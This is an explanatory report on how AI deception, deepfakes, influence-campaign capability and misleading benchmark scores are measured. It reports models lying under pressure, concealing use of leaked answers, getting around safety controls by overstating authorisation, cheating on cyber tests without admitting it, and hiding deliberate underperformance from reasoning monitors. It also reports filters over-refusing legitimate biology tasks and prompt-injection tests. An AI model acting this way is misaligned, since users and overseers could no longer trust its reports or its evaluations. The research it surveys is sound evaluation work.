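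Whether such a reply is deceptive depends on who reads it. Someone who asked for a conspiracy story isn't misled, but a customer who never sees the system prompt could be. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) uses a version of MASK that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying. By this measure, Grok 4.6 was dishonest in 1.90% of cases and Grok 4.5 in 0.67%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says that in 2025 xAI reported a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9% for another model, Grok Code Fast 1. Because both the model and the grading differ, these figures don't show how much more honest xAI's models have become. Excluding real role-play brings the test closer to the definition of deception, but it could also let a company excuse lies as role-play, and xAI doesn't say how many replies it excluded.

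### Reasoning, simulated users and dark patterns

*Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeceptionBench, a set of 180 handwritten scenarios for detecting conflict between a model's underlying goals and its behaviour. Each scenario gives the model an outside goal meant to draw it away from what it would otherwise aim for. The scenarios cover flattery, breaking rules to reach a goal, evading honest answers, behaving well only when monitored, and deliberately underperforming. The conflict can appear in the model's written reasoning but not in its final answer.

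Two benchmarks are named DeceptionBench, so a published score may come from either. One is by Ji and colleagues, and the other is a 2025 test by Huang and colleagues of deception in real-world scenarios. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) cites both. The scores Ji and colleagues published cover models available by May 2025, so they are poor evidence about current models.

In *OpenDeception* (2025), Wu, Pan and colleagues tested deception in conversation using 50 scenarios on fraud, product promotion, personal safety, emotional deception and the theft of private information. One model played an agent with something to gain, and another played the user. The researchers read the agent's reasoning for signs that it intended to deceive, then checked whether the simulated user was deceived. Across 11 models, the rate of deceptive intention was above 80% and the success rate was above 50%. The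 intention rate is more useful because simulated users are poor substitutes for people.

*DarkBench* (2025), by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, tests chatbots for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. It uses 660 prompts to test for six of these patterns, including favouring the developer's own products, posing as a friend to keep the user talking, and changing the meaning of a text while supposedly only rewording it. Other models graded the replies. The 14 models tested showed a dark pattern in 48% of cases on average, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%.

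DarkBench is better at finding replies that could mislead or exploit users than at showing that a model meant to do so, because it doesn't compare a reply with what the model would otherwise say. For example, a chatbot that changes the meaning of a customer's letter may have done so deliberately or by mistake. One of DarkBench's six categories, harmful content, needn't involve deception at all.

### Who wants the lie?

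A model may lie because a user asks it to, for example by writing a false press release. This is misuse, and the people deceived are usually outside the conversation. A model may also lie without being asked, for example by telling a user that it has finished a job it hasn't done. In its 2024 call, Anthropic listed this second kind of deception under misalignment, separately from disinformation and other social manipulation. A company can try to stop misuse by filtering requests, but when a model lies without being asked, there is no deceptive request to filter.

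MASK mixes prompts that directly request a false position with prompts that don't. Scale Labs reports that direct requests make up about half of the prompts in the disinformation category and 15–25% of those in other categories. Weighted by category size, that is roughly 19–28% of the private set. A model could therefore improve its score considerably by refusing to help users lie, without becoming any more truthful about its own work.

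*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) separates two kinds of deception in software development, with 720 tests in Chinese and English. Some test whether a model presents a client's requirements as achievable after recognising that they are impossible or contradictory. Others test whether it helps a user fabricate or conceal something. Across the seven models tested, deception was substantial even without any reward or pressure, though the rates varied considerably between models. Filters missed many of the deceptive requests, and reminding the models to be honest reduced the deception but did not eliminate it.

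One honesty score isn't enough, because a model can do worse on one test and better on another. Mythos 5.1 did worse than its predecessors on MASK because it followed instructions to state falsehoods. But in Anthropic's automated audit, where another model ran it through about 4,100 simulated investigations, it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Anthropic also searched training records for clear cases where a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the rate was 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Opus 4.6.

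A model can also mislead by leaving something out, which MASK doesn't measure. Anthropic gave its models programming tasks with the solution left somewhere in the files. The sample was small, but 70.1% of the time Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user. Some users may not care where a working fix came from, but the omission would seriously mislead anyone using the task to judge the model's skill.

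### Do models have beliefs and intentions?

Calling a statement a lie implies that the speaker believes one thing and intends the listener to believe another. Sceptics doubt that a language model has beliefs or intentions in this sense. It produces text in response to a prompt, so its answer to a neutral prompt may be no better evidence of what it "really" thinks than its answer under pressure.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and use a modest definition. They count an answer as a model's "belief" if it stays the same when testers repeat the question and fits the model's answers to related questions. They cite research in which a model that had encoded a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, used it consistently across different prompts. This definition is enough for most practical purposes, even if philosophers disagree about what to call the information a model holds.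 The customer with the allergy needs to know whether the chatbot had the right information and gave her something else.

After GPT-4o had replied under pressure, the researchers also asked it whether it had told the truth. Its answers matched their classification of its replies 83.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the model could recognise its statements as false once the pressure was gone, but weaker evidence that it meant to mislead anyone when it made them.

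Intention to deceive is harder to establish, and MASK doesn't test for it directly. Its designers chose situations in which a false reply would plausibly mislead somebody, and assumed the intention from the situation. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests for intention more directly, with 1,532 test cases from 28 professional settings. Each case has a neutral version and one with an inducement to deceive. If a model makes more false statements when only the inducement changes, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. Deception increased across the nine models tested, including those that rarely deceived in the neutral version.

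This design shows that the inducement caused the change, but the model might still have been role-playing or following what it took to be an instruction. A tester could check for this by telling the model plainly that a real person will rely on the answer. If it still gives the false answer, role-play becomes a less convincing explanation. A stable tendency to mislead people when there is an incentive is a safety concern even if "intention" turns out to be the wrong word for it.

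### Can testers trust a model's written reasoning?

DeceptionBench and OpenDeception both rely on written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Anthropic examined transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In some, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the tool suggested that the model had already decided. In others, the model made something up while its internal activity appeared to identify the material as invented. The finished model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

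Written reasoning is still useful evidence when it reveals deception. If a model writes that a claim is false and then asserts it, as Mythos 5.1 did with the moon landing, error is not a plausible explanation. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence of honesty. MASK avoids this problem by comparing only answers, so testers can also use it on models whose reasoning is hidden. Reading a model's internal activity could eventually provide a better check, but the tool's translations may be wrong. Testers also can't use the flagged transcripts to estimate how common the behaviour is, because Anthropic chose them for being suspicious.

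### Do staged tests predict behaviour with ordinary users?

MASK's scores exaggerate how often the models it was built around would lie in everyday use, because its designers collected prompts that worked against particular models from 2024, and most people never put a chatbot under that kind of pressure. The designers did avoid obvious fiction and placeholder names. Newer models may also look more honest partly because the prompts weren't chosen to catch them. The critic who reported xAI's 71.9% objects more broadly in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". Writing a false press release on request is indeed very different from secretly working against one's developers.

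One way to test for deception is to give models more ordinary work without suggesting that they lie. In *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) put a model in charge of another that refused to do a task, then checked whether the manager made threats or lied about the result. Behavior differed clearly by developer, and Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor falsely reported success. The setting is still artificial, but the manager has to come up with any lie itself.

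Real incidents, such as Claude Mythos 5's attempt to deceive a software maintainer during AISI's July 2026 cyber tests, provide another check. Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model got around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of responses, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These workarounds seemed aimed at finishing the user's task. Anthropic found no long-running strategic deception, but this kind of monitoring would be most likely to miss a model that deceived people well.

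## Can the effect of deepfakes and AI-made misinformation be measured?

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intentions of the person spreading it. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows something that never happened. Some deepfakes are obvious jokes, and plenty of disinformation involves no AI.

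Real cases don't always fit these definitions neatly. In the 2026 campaign, a Republican committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reading his old social media posts aloud. The American Prospect's *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes* (2026) noted that "AI Generated" appeared in tiny letters in one corner. Talarico had written the posts but never made the recording, so the fake video could still give viewers accurate information about his past statements.

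Suppose that a rival posts a deepfake of rats in a bakery's kitchen. The bakery loses business only if all of the following happen:

1. An AI tool produces a convincing video.
2. Viewers don't recognise it as fake.
3. They come to believe that the kitchen has rats.
4. Enough customers see it.
5. Those customers buy their bread elsewhere.

Most published tests measure whether tools will make false content and whether people can recognise it. How many people see the content, believe it and act on it matters at least as much. If 100,000 voters see a fake and half of them believe it, the fake changes 500 votes if one believer in 100 votes differently, but only five if one in 10,000 does. Nobody has a good estimate of the proportion of believers who vote differently.

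### Will AI tools make false content?

Testers usually ask a tool for false content and count how often it produces it. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* tested four image generators with 40 prompts each about the American election and got election disinformation in 41% of the 160 tests. The same organisation tested six voice-cloning tools that year and got convincing false statements in 80% of 240 attempts. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) reported that Sora 2, the video generator OpenAI released in autumn 2025, made realistic videos of false claims in 16 of 20 attempts.

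These rates don't show a trend, because each team chose its own prompts. The Sora 2 figure is also imprecise. With only 20 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%.

The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, ran a broader test between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every image, video and audio tool the centre tested produced convincing false content. The fakes included a raid on a voter registration drive and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. The centre repeated its image tests on six generators in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered such requests with cartoons. Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark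 on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

A single tool's refusal rate is a poor measure of what a determined person can get. When testers asked the generator Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. The testers then uploaded the picture to Gemini, which replaced the mail with ballots. Rules also differ widely between companies. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself* describes a test in which researchers asked six generators for images of 15 public figures at a protest and found inconsistent restrictions.

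Safeguards on text seem stronger. All six chatbots in the Brennan Center's study declined to endorse false claims about elections, even under pressure. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 with 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests about elections. The model handled 99.67% of the harmful requests acceptably and refused none of the harmless ones. In longer conversations, where a user could rephrase a refused request, it responded appropriately 90% of the time. In one such conversation, it kept refusing to write a list of invented supporters but described how to create one.

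Building these tests also introduces some irrelevant questions. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes a process in which outside experts first probe the company's models by hand, and a model then expands their questions into hundreds more. Staff checked 64 of over 700 questions generated this way and found that 89% were relevant.

All of these tests measure safeguards, and they can't set an upper limit on what is possible, because anyone can run an open-weight image generator without a company's filters. A motivated person can probably already make a convincing fake.

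### Can people recognise a deepfake?

The largest review is a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, which combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people correctly told deepfakes from real content 55.5% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.9% to 62.1%. That interval includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the result is statistically compatible with people having no ability to tell the difference.

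Later reviews report similar results. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) found nine studies that reported how accurately people identify fake photographs of faces, and in many of them untrained participants scored near chance. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites research on political videos in which people did only slightly better than chance, even when researchers warned them or paid them for correct answers. Teaching people what to look for helped a little at best. According to *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people also overestimate their ability to spot fakes and rely on visual cues that don't distinguish real videos from fake ones.

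Some groups do much better on some tests. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) tested 80 deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing people in person. When only the sound was fake, the 15 hard-of-hearing participants were right 90% of the time, about as often as hearing participants. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on which fakes the researchers choose, and an average across studies of fakes made with older tools may overstate how well people detect the newest ones.

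Laboratory tests also differ from ordinary life in ways that could raise or lower participants' accuracy. Participants know that some of the clips are fake, so they look more carefully than someone scrolling on a phone. But they usually can't check who posted a clip or whether any newspaper has reported the event, and those checks may be the best way to catch a good fake.

Accuracy in a test with equal numbers of fake and genuine videos also doesn't show how many genuine videos people would wrongly reject when fakes are rare. Suppose someone watches 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, and judges 55% of each kind correctly. They will catch 55 fakes and wrongly reject 4,455 genuine videos. Even at 90% accuracy, they would catch 90 fakes and reject 990 genuine videos. If fakes are rare, people who become more suspicious without becoming more accurate will mostly be doubting genuine videos.

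Software can help detect deepfakes, but it becomes outdated quickly. *Fooling the Mind Twice* reports that specialised detectors beat people on the usual tests. But when Chandra and colleagues collected deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024, openly available detectors performed 45% to 50% worse on them than on older benchmarks. Detectors learn the traces that particular generators leave, and new generators may not leave the same ones.

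General chatbots are even worse at identifying AI-made videos. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three of them on Sora videos without watermarks. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-made 95% of the time, Gemini 78%, and ChatGPT, which comes from the same company as Sora, 92.5%. Sora puts a watermark on all its videos, but users can easily remove it. A California law now requires companies to put digital labels in AI-generated images, but Ahmed's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026) reports that most chatbots don't check for them.

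### Is fake video more persuasive than fake text?

In the best-known experiment on whether deepfakes deceive people, a deepfake video was about as convincing as an audio recording or a text headline about the same invented political scandal. Barari, Lucas and Munger showed more than 5,700 Americans a simulated news feed containing the scandal in one of these forms. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed that the scandal had happened.

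Without the comparison with text, the study would have shown that deepfakes deceive almost half the public, but not whether they deceive more people than text does. However, the experiment used videos from several years ago, and a single clip about a politician people already knew. Better video, or many clips that seem to confirm one another, might have a larger effect.

A video can also be believable without being very persuasive. In two experiments with 7,609 Americans, published in 2021, Wittenberg and colleagues compared genuine political videos with written versions of the same content. People were more likely to believe that the events had happened when they watched the video than when they read the text, but the video had only a slightly larger effect on their attitudes and intended behaviour. A test that measures only belief will therefore tend to exaggerate how much more persuasive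 video is than text.

Warnings don't reliably undo a deepfake's effect. Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even after a specific warning that the video was fake, and even when they said they believed the warning. The researchers couldn't rule out that the framing of the task explained part of this, since people who are asked about a video may assume they should use it. But if the result holds in ordinary life, it weakens the case for labels, even ones larger than the label on the Talarico video. It also means that recognising a fake and resisting its influence are separate abilities, and almost all detection research measures only the first.

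### Why the effect in public life is so hard to measure

The effect of a fake is harder to measure in an election than in a laboratory, where researchers can decide at random who sees it. Everybody lives through the same campaign, and the people who see a particular fake differ in other ways from those who don't. Shortly before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but it might have lost anyway, and researchers can't observe the same election without the recording.

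Polls are too imprecise to help much. A poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for a party with support near 50%. The difference between two such polls, one taken before a fake appeared and one after, has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A shift smaller than about 4.4 points could therefore easily be due to chance, yet a one-point shift can decide a close race.

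Misleading content made without AI complicates the comparison further. Someone who wants to mislead voters can put a false caption on an old photograph, slow down a recording so that a politician sounds drunk, or just lie. After the 2024 elections, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 political deepfakes from around the world. They found that half weren't meant to deceive, and judged that for the rest, someone could have made similarly misleading content cheaply without AI. To estimate what AI added, a researcher would need to know what effect the same lie would have had without it.

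Reach should be the easiest part to measure because platforms record who sees what, but the companies keep most of that data private. X ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many of them had used to follow posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-period misinformation that its fact-checkers rated in 2024. That figure is useful, but it covers only what fact-checkers noticed and chose to rate, and outsiders can't check it.

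Effects other than changed votes are also worth measuring. In Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said that misinformation had led to threats of violence against election officials, and that part of the problem was related to AI. A false story could cause this kind of harm by convincing a few angry people, without any detectable effect on public opinion.

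### Doubt about genuine recordings

Convincing fakes can also do damage by giving people a reason to reject real evidence. When this helps a guilty politician, researchers call the benefit the "liar's dividend". Atlantic Council (2024) describes a variation from the American presidential campaign, when Donald Trump claimed that genuine images of the crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were AI-made. He was denying evidence that his opponent was popular, rather than escaping blame.

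Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the liar's dividend in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal, and some then read a statement from the politician dismissing the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but did little when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before good AI video was widely available. Denials of video evidence might work better now, because people have more reason to think that a video could be fake.

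Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that general warnings about deepfakes didn't help people identify fake political videos, but did make them disbelieve real ones. Walker reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) that experts worried about the same effect in the midterms.

Tests of AI tools don't measure the harm of people doubting genuine recordings, since this can occur without anyone making a fake. The harm doesn't depend on how good a particular model is, and a company can't reduce it by making its own model refuse more requests. Researchers could track it by showing people genuine recordings each year and asking if they are real, which would be much easier than measuring the effect of fakes on votes.

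### Testing whether a model can run an influence campaign

Making one fake is a small part of an influence campaign, which also needs accounts, an audience and a way to evade the platform's moderators. AI developers have started to test whether a model can manage the whole operation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a simulated social media test with two scenarios. In one, a user ordered the model to discourage people from voting for a particular candidate, and in the other, the user ordered it to inflame social and political divisions. Anthropic scored each campaign on 70 criteria.

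By July, Anthropic had introduced a harder test that included a multi-week campaign, account bans and posting limits. It ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score at the hardest level.

| Model (reduced harmlessness training) | Test | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April, share of 70 criteria | 41.8% | 34.0% |
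| Claude Opus 4.6 | April, share of 70 criteria | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, share of 70 criteria | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Updated, points out of 32 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Updated, points out of 32 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Updated, points out of 32 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The 59.5% score means that Mythos Preview met about 42 of the 70 criteria on average, not that three in five campaigns would have worked. Anthropic concluded that the model still needed substantial human direction for most steps and couldn't effectively manage a network of false identities by itself, and outside evaluators agreed. The fully trained version scored close to zero because it generally refused to start.

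The September result for Mythos 5.1 was harder to interpret. Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold is for a model that can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, win people's trust and exploit it, and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. Its score was near the top of the scale, and its targets were simulated users played by Claude.

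Both reasons are sound, but Anthropic relied on the same simulation in July, when it reported that Opus 5 was "well below" the level needed for an autonomous operation. The two models' scores in the polarisation scenario differ by only 2.5 points. Treating the results differently is defensible, because a model that can't keep its accounts running will fail whoever the audience is, whereas one that can may still persuade nobody. But a test that can rule out a capability and never firmly establish it is of limited use once models do well on it. Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic version.

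Real operations show what people attempt, but not how well it works. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes influence operations among the misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case in the report involved its most capable class of models. OpenAI reported in October that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Ahmed notes that legitimate outlets published some of this work, which is evidence that the stories could pass an editor. It is unknown how many people read them or whether any reader changed their mind.

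### Have fears about AI in elections come true?

Many people worried about AI-made misinformation before the 2024 elections. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI and elections, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about AI-made fake content, and another survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. The essay argues that the evidence doesn't justify the alarm, because changing many people's minds is difficult. It adds that there was already more misinformation than most people would ever pay attention to, so making it cheaper to produce has little effect.

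The record of 2024 mostly supports this view. Deepfakes appeared in many countries, but nobody has shown that one decided a national election. OpenAI said it rejected over 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. This shows demand, although many of the requests must have been jokes, and people may have taken refused requests to other tools.

Others think 2024 was too early. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) quotes Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, as saying that "we've only seen the tip of the iceberg". The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) took a similar position shortly before the midterms. In a poll reported by the Gettysburg Connection, 85% of Americans thought AI-generated political content was likely to spread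 misleading information during the campaign.

They were right about the growth. By October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-made adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. People's Daily Online's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reports that the project considered its figure almost certainly too low, because AI use is hard to detect. Campaigns paid for much of this openly. One group spent a six-figure sum on an advert in which a fake Talarico sang in a dress. Few viewers can have mistaken it for a real recording.

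Spending shows what campaigns expected to work, and they may have been wrong. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) points to some evidence that AI-made adverts could be counterproductive. Ten days before the 3 November vote, Dale Leal wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that their electoral and social impact was yet to be seen. A month after the vote, no public study appears to have measured it.

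The worried side mostly cites how much AI content there is and how realistic it looks, while the sceptics mostly cite how little it changes people's minds, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. On present evidence, the sceptics have the better case about national election results. Their case is weaker for local races, where a few hundred votes can matter and there are few reporters to expose a fake. It is weaker still for the loss of trust in real recordings, which election results wouldn't reveal.

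Part of the effect can be measured. Campaign consultants already test ordinary adverts by showing them to randomly chosen voters and comparing their views with those of a control group. The same method would work for an AI-made advert, and comparing it with a conventional advert making the same claim would separate the effect of using AI from the effect of the message. The test would measure only the effect of one viewing on people who agreed to take part, not the effect of a whole campaign.

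## When does a test score mislead?

A test score can be too high or too low. It makes a model look safer than it is if it understates a dangerous ability or overstates good behaviour, such as honesty.

### Weak elicitation

A test score can understate a model's ability if testers put too little effort into getting its best performance, which is called elicitation. Suppose testers give a model one attempt at each question, with no time to reason and no search tool, and it scores 40%. A user who can ask again, or let the model look things up, may get much better answers than the score suggests.

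Even trivial choices about a test's format can change the score. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that relabelling the options in a multiple-choice test, or adding a space before the answer, could change a model's accuracy by about 5%. Stanford University's evaluation project HELM didn't use the conversation format that Anthropic had trained its models on, so its results gave a misleading impression of how good those models were.

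A test score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so retrying eliminated most of its failures. GPT-5.6 Sol improved only from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol had been equally likely to solve every task, four independent attempts would have raised its score to about 96%. Its failures were evidently concentrated on tasks that it kept failing, where extra attempts help much less.

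Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* asked for research that would help testers put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do within a given budget. This is difficult because a model may have an ability even if every method testers try fails to bring it out. People also find better prompts and tools after a model's release, so a low score becomes less reassuring with time.

Outside testers have a further disadvantage. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that most expertise in getting the best from models was inside AI companies. After one outside audit, Anthropic's staff realised they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known more about the auditors' methods. But auditors usually withhold those details so that the company can't prepare the model for the test.

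### Refusals

A model that refuses a question may know the answer. For its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio received several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. One of its tests measures whether an agent can get around the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. The versions with full safeguards refused every request, so they would have scored zero if SecureBio had counted refusals as failures. A version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%.

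Evaluators ask for versions of a model without safeguards so that they can measure its underlying ability. That ability matters because users sometimes get past filters, and companies switch some filters off for trusted customers.

Testing the safeguards separately can also reveal a weakness that a test of the whole system would miss. With OpenAI's filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. With the filters on, the system still refused every request. After SecureBio reported this weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

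When a model refuses only some questions, testers can calculate a refusal-corrected score by leaving those questions out. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly. Its raw score is 36%, and its refusal-corrected score is 36/60, or 60%. This assumes that it would have done equally well on the questions it refused. If those were the hardest, 60% is too high. The tester can be certain only that the model would have scored between 36% and 76% if it had answered every question.

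OpenAI has used the upper end of that range on some biology tests by counting refusals as correct answers. This is cautious for a single model, but it complicates comparisons because a new model that refuses more will appear more capable. No correction works well when refusals are very common. SecureBio reported that another unreleased model's high refusal rate limited its analysis of a protein-design test even after correction.

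Researchers who can't get a version of a model without safeguards may measure the filters rather than the model's ability. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 legitimate biology tasks adapted from published research. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%, and most refusals came from the companies' filters. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%.

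Filters can cause a score to combine the work of two models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, roughly 8% of the tasks in one widely used index were passed from Claude Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The published score measured the product fairly but was less accurate for Fable 5 alone.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also recognise a test of dangerous abilities and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but it had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously.

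Newer models may be harder to catch when they deliberately underperform on a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could do this without being detected by OpenAI's monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade the monitoring, so the result is evidence that it can hide underperformance, but not that it is inclined to. A surprisingly low score is still much more likely to come from refusals or from testers failing to draw out the model's full ability. But if a model did start to underperform without being told to, its written reasoning might not reveal it.

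### Familiar questions and shortcuts

If the bakery publishes its quiz online, the next model may learn the answers during training, which researchers call contamination. A score of 95% would then be evidence of memorisation, and the model might still fail on a new question about bread. In 2023 Anthropic compared contamination to students seeing an exam in advance, and noted that it was most likely with popular tests. It had also found that some questions in one such test, the Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark, had wrong answer keys or no right answer, so a perfect score there would be a reason to suspect memorisation.

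Contamination can distort comparisons between models as well as individual scores. On ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. On OpenAI's version with recent flaws, Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times Sol's 5.5%. Whether or not contamination caused the drop, the older test was a poor guide to how the two models compare on current software.

Open Philanthropy asked test-builders to keep a representative set of questions private and measure how much better models do on the public ones. A large gap suggests contamination, but a small gap is reassuring only if the private questions have stayed private.

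A shortcut is a feature of a question that helps a model find the right answer without the skill being tested. If the longest option in the bakery's quiz is usually correct, a model can score well while knowing little about baking. Wrong options that are easy to rule out are another shortcut. Batalis gives the example of asking for the capital of Laos with the options London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who couldn't name the capital without the options will get it right by elimination.

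Testers can look for shortcuts by rewriting the test and seeing whether scores fall, as SecureBio did with the Virology Capabilities Test.

### Cheating

In July 2026, AISI reported that all five models it had checked for cheating had attempted it on its capture-the-flag cyber tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against the rules. Some models searched the internet for the solution or attacked a system that wasn't the target. AISI had not prompted any of them to cheat.

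Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, based on 475 runs for each model.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Chance can't easily explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, but it could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. It thinks the way a company trains a model has a large influence on how much it cheats.

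AISI used another model to search the transcripts for cheating. Because this monitor probably missed some cases, the cheating rates are lower limits. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI doesn't assume that they meant to deceive anyone, and some may have misunderstood the rules.

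AISI's staff read the transcripts of its published capability tests and know of no cheating that has inflated the results, so these findings don't mean that 8% to 14% of its published successes are false. This review is a good reason to trust AISI's scores more than those of a tester who checks only the final answers, though reviewers can rule out only the kinds of cheating they can spot.

In other cases, cheating has left testers without a usable score. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR treated the cheating:

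| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the estimate too low, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had kept trying. Counting it as a success gives credit for an ability the test wasn't meant to measure. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. METR didn't consider any of the three resulting estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, but based this on the general trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI.

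### Tests that every model passes

An easy test of dangerous abilities is useful for clearing models that fail it, but once every model passes, the test is saturated and can't clear any. Open Philanthropy, like Anthropic in its 2024 call, therefore wanted harder tests, on which a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

Saturation causes a different problem for tests of good behaviour. Suppose the bakery uses 500 prompts to test whether a chatbot will insult customers, and no chatbot on the market produces an insult. The result doesn't help the bakery choose between them. By the usual one-sided 95% bound, each chatbot's true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 insults in 10,000 conversations. And if developers have trained their models on similar prompts, most of the remaining failures will occur in situations that the test leaves out.

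OpenAI has dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models were scoring near the maximum on them. On a newer test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. The scores differ by less than four percentage points, but the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. When scores are this high, the failure rate is a better guide to progress.

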